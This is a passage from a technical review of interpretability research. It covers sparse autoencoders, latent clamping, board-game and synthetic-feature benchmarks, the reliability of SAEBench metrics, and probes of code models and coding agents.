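The "input and decoder" version also has an extra learned offset. Top-k was better in nearly every case, but it performed very badly when the reconstruction was normalised, perhaps because the second block then received vectors of the wrong length. Each figure is an average over several SAE sizes and penalty strengths, so 50% could mean that half the SAEs worked well and half failed. The L1 figures may partly reflect the penalty strengths the researchers chose to try. They write that L1 SAEs consistently fail to produce interpretable latents, but their list includes an interpretable L1 latent that marks the last token of an arithmetic expression with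 a correlation of 0.984.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give a reason why the type of SAE matters so much. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster of activations that no flat boundary separates from the rest. They tested this on artificial clusters in two dimensions, using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the latent is active) with recall (how many of the property's occurrences the latent catches). ReLU latents reached a perfect 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. Their own design, SpaDE, which compares each activation with a set of learned reference points, scored 1 on both.

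They then trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned Menon and colleagues' English grammar. SpaDE again had latents with perfect F1 scores for the parts of speech, while ReLU latents scored lower and did best at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. Top-k SAEs needed different values of k because the parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions. No single setting of either older design suited the whole grammar, even though it has only six parts of speech. But F1 scores only measure correlation, and Menon and colleagues' latents also correlated almost perfectly with parts of speech.

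### Clamping the latents

To test whether the network used these latents, Menon and colleagues clamped (fixed) a latent at a chosen value, decoded the result and ran the second block on it. The values ranged from −v to v, where v was the latent's largest magnitude on a sample of strings.

For the arithmetic network, they clamped the latent that is active when one more expression is needed. If the network relied on this latent, a high value should make it write one more expression and stop, whatever the prompt required. In the four examples they show, the prompts needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network wrote exactly that many whether the latent was set to −v, 0 or v. For the English network, they clamped the adjective latent at every token during generation. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences barely changed across the 11 values they tried. Latents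 for other parts of speech gave similar results.

They then changed the SAE's training objective. Let g(z) be the network's output scores when the second block runs on the activation decoded from z. For two tokens in the same string with latents z₁ and z₂, and a random number a between 0 and 1, the added causal loss is the squared difference between

- g(a z₁ + (1 − a) z₂) and a g(z₁) + (1 − a) g(z₂)

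Each token is paired with the one whose latents are closest to its own. The idea is that moving part of the way from one token's latents to another's should move the output equally far.

With this loss, clamping worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In the English grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, and raising the adjective latent produced more nouns. Raising the verb latent produced fewer verbs, since a verb can't directly follow another verb. But when clamping changed the mix of words a lot, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. The method also produced no interpretable latents for Dyck-2 or arithmetic.

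Menon and colleagues explain this pattern by the causal loss, which rewards outputs that depend linearly on the latents. This favours latents that act through the MLP, which is closer to linear than attention. An adjective, verb or adverb determines by itself what may come next, but the words allowed after a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, so the network needs attention to look back. Brackets and arithmetic also require looking back. A test on the adjective latent supports this explanation. When the researchers clamped the latent but let only the MLP's output change, the predictions were almost the same as with the full clamp (a KL divergence of 0.0065). When they let only the attention output change, the predictions were almost the same as the original ones (0.00009).

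The name "causal loss" slightly overstates what the loss ensures, because a latent with no effect also satisfies it. Only the need to reconstruct the activations prevents training from making every latent inert. Successful clamping also doesn't prove that the network normally uses the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit. The ungrammatical sentences could be a sign of something similar here.

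### Redundant or merely correlated

The original null result has at least two possible explanations. The network may store the number of missing expressions in several places, so changing one copy makes no difference. Alternatively, the latent may correlate with that number without being part of the network's calculation. On the arithmetic prompts, the network wrote the right number of expressions even with the latent fixed at the wrong value, so it must have obtained the number from somewhere else, either from other latents or by recomputing it from the tokens in the second block. It is still unknown whether the latent is a spare copy of the number.

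A latent can also fail an ablation test if its direction matches a feature but it never activates when the feature is present (Bal, 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). That can't be the problem here, because Menon and colleagues chose their latents based on when they activate.

A two-step test could distinguish a spare copy from a mere correlate:

1. Take two prompts, one that needs one more expression and one that needs three. Find all the directions in the activations that predict this number, and swap the values along them between the prompts. If the network then writes the number of expressions that belongs to the other prompt, it uses information stored along those directions.
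2. Hold all of those directions at their average values, except for the latent's own, and clamp the latent again. If it is a spare copy, the output should now follow it. If it only correlates with the number, clamping should still do nothing.

If the first step has no effect, the second block probably recalculates the number from the tokens, and the researcher would have to intervene there. The second step could also push the network into states it never normally enters, so a failure would be less informative than a success. Measuring next-token probabilities as well as the finished text would help, since changing one of several copies might shift those probabilities slightly without changing the text.

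*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) comes close to the first step. This follow-up to work by Tiwari and colleagues trains a linear probe for stack depth, then removes the probe's main direction from the activations while the transformer runs. Prediction accuracy collapses almost completely, so the network evidently depends on something along that direction. Removing a direction is less precise than swapping values, though, because the same direction may carry other information. The result also doesn't show whether the network has a stack or a counter.

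On harder tasks, removing the probe's direction may have no effect. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a network of 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly revising two internal states. Linear probes detected whether a Sudoku cell broke the row, column or box rule with about 88% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random directions. Setting the 50 most active SAE latents to zero lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 percentage points, only slightly more than the 3.40 points for 50 random latents. In a version of the network trained with a different method, the losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

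Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the activations. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it cleanly. They ranked latents by how active they were and not by how well they matched a rule of the puzzle. They also passed the activations through the SAE in both conditions, so both losses may include the damage done by an imperfect reconstruction, which could make them look alike. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that avoids this problem:

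- x_new = x + W_dec (z_new − z)

It adds only the change in the latents to the original activation, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

SAEs also failed an intervention test in *Priors in Time* (2025), where the network's next token depends on its position in a graph with nine nodes. Changing the latents of ordinary SAEs essentially never changed the position that the network acted on. A method that separates what the context predicts from what is new succeeded for four of the nine nodes. Menon and colleagues' null result is therefore not specific to their small grammars. Nobody seems to have run the second step of the test above on any of these networks.

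### Chess and Othello boards

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to score SAEs automatically. They trained over 500 SAEs on each of two transformers that had learned to predict moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from random legal games of Othello. As in the earlier Othello studies, the transformers saw only the moves. For chess, the researchers defined 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, plus strategic properties such as whether a piece is pinned. For Othello, they labelled each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, because probes had succeeded with those labels in earlier work.

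They introduced two metrics, both of which count a latent as "on" if it exceeds a certain fraction of its maximum value:

- Coverage takes the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property, then averages over the properties.
- Board reconstruction first labels each latent with every property that holds at least 95% of the time when the latent is on. On new games, it predicts a property whenever any latent with that label is on, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

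The best scores were:

| Game and metric | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

(A more detailed table in the same paper gives the chess SAEs only 0.41 and 0.67, so the exact gap is uncertain.) The researchers infer that SAEs don't capture all the information in the activations. SAEs are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they train without labels, while each probe trains on labels for the property it has to predict.

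Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose there is a pawn on e4 in 100 positions, and a latent is on in 30 of them and nowhere else. As a detector of that pawn, it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, which gives an F1 score of only 0.46. If other latents of this kind account for the remaining 70 positions, reconstruction can be perfect while coverage stays low. The network may store such combinations, in which case an SAE that correctly found them would score lower on coverage. The board is ground truth about the data, but coverage is a valid measure of the SAE only if the network's features divide the board the way the researchers did.

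The random network provides a baseline for the strategic properties. For whether a player still has a queen, the best SAE reconstruction score was 0.97 on the trained chess network and 0.95 on the random one. For whether the player can give check, coverage was 0.54 and 0.52. Neither score is strong evidence of what the trained network learned, because the random network did almost as well. A latent that is always active would get a coverage of 0.52 for any property that holds in 35% of positions. By contrast, a latent for being in check scored a perfect 1 on the trained network and 0.13 on the random one.

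How far the game has progressed is another shortcut, since most pieces start on known squares. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ignored pieces that were still on their starting squares. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on these metrics than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by the usual measures, which are the number of active latents and how well the transformer predicts moves from the reconstructed activations. The researchers also tested p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with Σ zᵢᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty on a latent with value 10 is only about 1.6 times the penalty on one with value 1, so there is less pressure to shrink large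 values. SAEs trained this way had about the same coverage as gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation.

Later studies differ on how well the metrics distinguish types of SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared five types on the chess network and found no significant differences between their best scores. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight types on Othello and got reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. They chose SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, between 184 and 260, whereas in the Matryoshka study each type tended to do best with fewer than about 150. Some types may perform better than others when many latents are active, so a ranking at one level of sparsity may not hold at another.

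Cao and colleagues also point out a flaw in the Othello coverage score. The evaluation code divides by 192 properties, three for each square, but ignores the 64 for empty squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or about 0.67. They kept this calculation to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. If Karvonen and colleagues' SAE score of 0.52 was calculated the same way, it would be 0.78 when divided by only the 128 scored properties, which would remove more than half of the gap to the linear probe.

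Cao and colleagues then asked whether SAEs could help detect illegal moves without labels. They inserted illegal moves into Othello games and measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, compared with legal games at the same stage. The AUROC rose from 0.68 with the unmodified activations to about 0.75 with the latents of a gated SAE. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94 on its own test games, so a researcher who already had labels would have done better with the probe.

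## Artificial activations with planted features

A low coverage score on a board game may only mean that the network doesn't store one feature per square. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting features in artificial activations, so they know the true features. Because no network produces or uses these activations, the test can't show whether a latent matters to a computation.

### Three features in two dimensions

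Each artificial activation is a sum:

- a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here dᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature i, cᵢ is the feature's strength (zero when the feature is inactive), and b is a constant vector.

Take three features in two dimensions, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with its direction:

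| Active features | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 at strength 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 at strength 5 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 at strength 3 and 2 at strength 4 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the first row, feature 3 has a reading of 3 although it is inactive, an effect called interference. An encoder that ignores readings of 4 or less gets the first and third rows right but misses the weak feature in the second. Lowering the threshold to just under 3 catches that feature but produces false alarms in the first and third rows. The last two rows have identical activations, so no method can distinguish them from the activation alone. An SAE that favours few active latents will choose feature 3, which is likely to be right only if features 1 and 2 rarely occur together.

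Superposition works best when features are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that share one dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough. One way to do this is to point the features in opposite directions, so that a positive number indicates one and a negative number indicates the other. They then interfere only when both are active.

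### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their program produces each activation as follows:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from correlated bell curves. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which determines how often that happens.
2. It draws a strength for each active feature.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and its strength scales with the parent's. At most one child of each parent can be active, as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
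4. It adds up the active features and a constant vector.

The most common features have a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and about 34 features are active at once. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. This is deliberately fewer than the number of features, because they assume that the same is true of SAEs on language models. They used several measures:

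- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It is the average absolute cosine similarity within the pairs. A perfect score is 1, and random directions would get roughly 0.15.
- Uniqueness finds the true feature closest to each latent, counts how many different features this gives, and divides by the number of latents. It is low if many latents track the same feature.
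- Precision, recall and F1 treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature.

| Type of SAE | How it chooses active latents | Reconstruction | Recovery (MCC and F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves | poor | best |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs | middling | middling |
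| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each latent | middling | middling |
| Standard | L1 penalty | poor | poor |
| Matching pursuit | picks latents one at a time | best | poor |

A Matryoshka SAE had the best F1 score, about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information for a higher score. The comparison favours the probes a little, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, while an SAE latent counted as active whenever it was above zero.

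Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, as lowering the threshold does in the three-feature example. No setting gave near-perfect F1. Most of the ranking held when the correlations, frequencies or hierarchy depth changed. When feature strengths varied much more, the ranking changed and the standard SAE had the highest MCC.

Matching pursuit repeatedly chooses the latent with the highest reading and subtracts its contribution from what remains of the activation. In the last row of the three-feature table, it would choose feature 3 and subtract 5d₃, leaving nothing. The reconstruction would be perfect, even though the active features were 1 and 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested for this kind of error by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap between features. Explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for matching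 pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell, so it was using the overlap to reconstruct activations without finding the features. The researchers suggest this is why simple linear encoders have been hard to beat.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average and no correlations between them. Their SAEs also had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so having too few latents could not explain any failure to recover the features.

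When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Top-k SAEs, which keep exactly 20 latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success to the stricter limit on active latents. The result is still surprising because the true number of active features varies between inputs, and BatchTopK allows for that variation.

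They then varied the frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The frequencies explain much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot without learning the rest.

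Top-k's success also depends on how many latents it keeps active, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 features, in which top-k recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50.

The two research groups rank SAE types differently even on the same benchmark, SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka came last among the four types that Korznikov and colleagues tested. With a target of 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.309 for Matryoshka and 0.644 for top-k, a type that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first, but they used a different similarity measure and had adapted its training to leave fewer latents unused. Even when the true features are known, the ranking still depends on how each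 group trains its SAEs.

### Random baselines on real activations

Without known features, researchers can ask whether a trained SAE beats one that couldn't have learned much. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
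- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The evaluation included three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and a second uses the description to predict which passages activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. In the probing test, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, using only the most relevant latent. The editing test, called RAVEL, transfers latent values from one word to another. For example, after an edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan, the model should still answer that Parisians speak French.

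The best restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single version achieved all of these scores, as the results for BatchTopK on Gemma show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
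| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. With three random seeds per version, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small given how little freedom the baselines have, and high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

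The soft-frozen decoder can also change considerably during training. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 roughly halves the reachable similarity, to 0.31. The scores fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 on editing and from 0.659 to 0.637 on probing, so this freedom probably explains only part of the result.

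### Testing the benchmarks

Several of these tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a widely used suite of eight metrics. The paper applies them to over 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics when between 40 and 200 latents were active, despite weaker reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues acknowledge that they have no labels for a language model's internal features, so the metrics are substitutes for comparing latents with those features directly.

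Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to test the metrics themselves. Besides 35 trained SAEs, Chanin constructed a perfect one, whose latents have the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. A good metric should put it first. Chanin built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics:

- Sparse probing predicts whether a feature is active from the k most relevant latents.
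- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained where two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender. It removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much the classifier improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most for detecting one category, such as one profession, and checks whether this damages detection of that category more than of similar ones.

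The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the trained SAEs' MCC. The probing metric uses k = 1, 4 and 16, and the other two metrics use N = 10, 100 and 500.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (single features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones at the usual setting of N = 10, and with larger N, better SAEs tended to score worse. A likely reason is that a perfect SAE stores the unwanted property in one latent, so removing hundreds more can only do damage, while a poor SAE spreads the property over many latents, so removing them improves its score. TPP had practically no correlation with MCC at its usual setting of 10. Sparse probing did best, but with k = 16 almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even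 though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR and TPP also gave implausible results on Gemma, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial data. With N = 500, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, recommends against using either metric.

Another check used a real Gemma SAE and two damaged copies. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had random weights but the same average number of active latents.

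| SAE | Sparse probing | Interpretability | Editing (RAVEL) | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder directions made no difference to probing or interpretability, because both metrics use only the encoder. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder baseline still has a trained encoder, so its random directions don't count against it on either metric. The editing test does depend on the decoder, and the frozen-decoder SAE did much worse on it than the fully trained one.

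Chanin couldn't check interpretability or editing against planted features, because checking interpretability requires text and checking editing requires a language model. Choosing between similar SAEs is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best with each seed.

### The assumption of linear directions

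The features in all of these artificial data sets are linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes an SAE's failure especially informative, because it can't be explained by nonlinear features, which researchers often blame. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also argues that SAEs can fail even if every feature is linear.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since theirs has no correlations. Their argument is sound if their artificial data are otherwise no harder than real activations, but nobody can check this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they don't know how many features a language model has or how much those features overlap. Their approximation for the overlap of N random directions in D dimensions, √(ln N / D), gives about 2.5 times as much overlap in Korznikov and colleagues' data as in SynthSAEBench. A more realistic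 test might also have less overlap, which would probably make it easier.

Real features may also have other shapes. The networks that learned modular addition placed numbers around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) allows for this by replacing each direction with a subspace:

- x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …

The columns of Sᵢ span the subspace of feature i, and fᵢ is now a vector instead of a single number. An SAE might cover a circle with several latents, each active along one stretch of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that such features could explain several complaints about SAEs. Two training runs could divide the same curve differently and both be right, and changing one latent could push the activation off the curve and have little useful effect. MCC matches each feature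 to one latent, so it would count both runs as failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their benchmark but expect scoring to be difficult.

Success at recovering linear features from artificial data has so far been a poor guide to performance on real activations. Top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest artificial setting, but on Gemma, restricted versions of these and the other SAE types remained competitive with fully trained ones. Failures on artificial data have carried over better. Matching-pursuit SAEs trained on language models also reconstruct activations well but score poorly on SAEBench. The artificial data suggest a reason, which researchers could not have isolated in a language model because they cannot vary the overlap between features or check which features are active there.

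## Source code and program execution as labels

Source code provides partial ground truth for networks that people use, whereas artificial activations have complete ground truth but no network uses them. Programmers write code for practical purposes, and language models train on large amounts of it, so it is closer to ordinary text than bracket strings are. A parser can also work out the exact syntax tree of any valid program, and an interpreter can record the value of every variable at every step.

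### A program and its labels

Take four lines of Python:

```
total = 0
for x in [4, 7]:
    total = total + x
big = total > 10
```

Running them gives this trace (without the check that ends the loop):

| Step | Line | x | total | big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 11 | True |

A researcher can train probes on several kinds of label from this program. Parsing it shows that the `+` belongs to an addition inside an assignment inside a loop. Static analysis can establish that `total` accumulates values. Running the program gives final values of 7 for `x`, 11 for `total` and True for `big`.

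Execution labels can be ambiguous or easy to guess. A network reads line 3 once but the interpreter runs it twice, so `total` has no single correct value at that point in the text. The value of `x`, 7, is written in the program, so a probe that picked one of the four visible numbers at random would be right about `x` a quarter of the time. The 11 is harder to guess because it does not appear in the program and has to be calculated.

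### Recovering the syntax tree

In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried to recover whole syntax trees from the activations of five pretrained models. To get numbers that a simple probe could predict, they converted each tree to one with at most two branches per node and measured the height of the lowest node joining each pair of neighbouring tokens. For `selected = element` followed by `break`, the heights are 2, 1 and 3. Cutting the sequence at the largest height separates the assignment from `break`, and cutting at the next largest separates `selected` from `= element`. The ranking of the heights is therefore enough to rebuild the shape of the tree, and separate labels record the type of each node.

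The probe projects each token's 768-dimensional vector onto a smaller subspace, where the squared distances between neighbouring tokens should rank in the same order as the heights. The researchers trained it on 20,000 pieces of code per language. They counted a predicted node as correct if its type, first token and last token were all right. The table shows the F1 score at each network's best layer.

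| Network | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's initial token vectors only | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| The same vectors with random layers on top | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |

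The large gap between the first two rows and the rest shows that the probe doesn't do all the parsing itself. In all three languages, RoBERTa, which was trained on English, achieved over 80% of GraphCodeBERT's improvement over the random layers. The researchers conclude that RoBERTa can understand some of the syntax of code. A more modest explanation is that keywords, punctuation and repeated names reveal much of the tree, and any network that has learned to combine neighbouring tokens makes these clues easier for a probe to use. If so, only the last few points of F1 reflect what a model learned from code.

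The probe worked best with a subspace of 64 to 128 dimensions, so the researchers infer that the models encode syntax in a small part of their activations. But that figure depends on the probe, which cannot stretch or shrink directions and so does worse when its subspace includes irrelevant ones. Showing that the models use this subspace would require an intervention.

*DeepCodeProbe* (2024) reuses the same encoding of the tree. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) instead probes pairs of tokens to test whether they are siblings in the tree, measure how far apart they are in it, and test whether data flows from one to the other.

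### What a variable is for

Two programs with similar syntax can use a variable in different ways. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) labelled variables with eleven roles from research on how people understand programs. `total` in the example is a "gatherer", which accumulates values, while a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far. Their software assigned the roles by analysing 126,926 files in five programming languages without running them.

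Linear probes on five language models had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the best single SAE latent and 0.50 for guessing. But surface features of the code also predicted the labels well. For most-wanted holders (variables that store the best value found so far), a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters from the preceding code scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes.

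The next test used 1,698 pairs of programs, each made up of an original and a version edited to remove the variable's role. The probes scored the original higher in 81–88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the character-based classifier. But at their normal thresholds, the probes assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. They evidently detected the change, but other features of the code often outweighed it.

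The edits also showed that the SAEs' reconstructions lose information. Probes that used them instead of the original activations ranked the pairs correctly 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points less often. Steering the model by adding role-related directions to its activations often changed the roles in the code it wrote, but made the code less likely to be correct. When the researchers counted only programs that passed their tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

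### Redefining the language

A probe for execution may learn to run the program itself from the code recorded in the activations. Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid, and kept only five operations: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down.

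A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids, each pair giving a grid before and after the program ran, but not the states in between. Given five new pairs, the trained network wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time.

While the network wrote programs, probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. Their combined score (the geometric mean of the three accuracies) was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a two-layer probe. During the second half of training, these scores and the network's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

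Jin and Rinard redefined the operations, ran the same programs under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only a record of the grids and operations, the new probes should do as well as the original ones. Random labels, as in the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, would instead destroy the program's structure along with its meaning.

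They used two sets of new rules. The "flip" rules exchange left and right turns. The "adversarial" rules reassign everything, so that, for instance, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. For a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing north with no obstacles nearby, a short program has these effects:

| Operation | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | east, (0, 0) | west, (0, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
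| `move` | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | west, (0, 1) |
| `turnRight` | south, (1, 0) | south, (−1, 0) | west, (−1, 1) |

The probes' scores for the current state, in percent, were:

| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations contain only a record, because the scores fell under both sets of new rules. The two-layer probe's scores fell the least in both cases, which suggests that a powerful probe can do much of the interpretation itself.

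Both comparisons have weaknesses. The flip rules are as easy to follow as the original ones, but away from obstacles they just mirror the robot's path, so a probe could convert one state into the other and would lose little accuracy even if the network stored the original state. The adversarial rules are inherently harder because all five operations affect what the probe has to predict, whereas under the original rules the marker operations don't.

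The original rules also have an advantage because the prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up only under those rules. For the two-layer probe, the gap between the original and adversarial rules widens from 2.3 points for the state two steps back to 11.6 points for the state two steps ahead. This widening would be expected whether the network plans its program in advance or the probe picks up the robot's destination from the prompt.

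### Coding agents and their future edits

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran the test closest to everyday use. They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, tried to fix problems in real software. After every edit, they checked whether the program parsed, passed its tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, and failed any test that it had passed before. Linear probes then predicted these four properties from the model's activations.

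The probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 for passing all the tests, 0.84 for failing fewer tests and 0.78 for parsing. On one of the two benchmarks, the probes for parsing stayed below 0.60, probably because over 92% of the programs parsed, leaving few failures to learn from. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two test-related properties.

The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests at later steps. For Laguna-XS.2, as the probes predicted up to 25 steps ahead, the AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on one benchmark and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other, then levelled off slightly above chance. The researchers call this range the agent's "latent programming horizon" and argue that the model anticipates programs it hasn't written yet.

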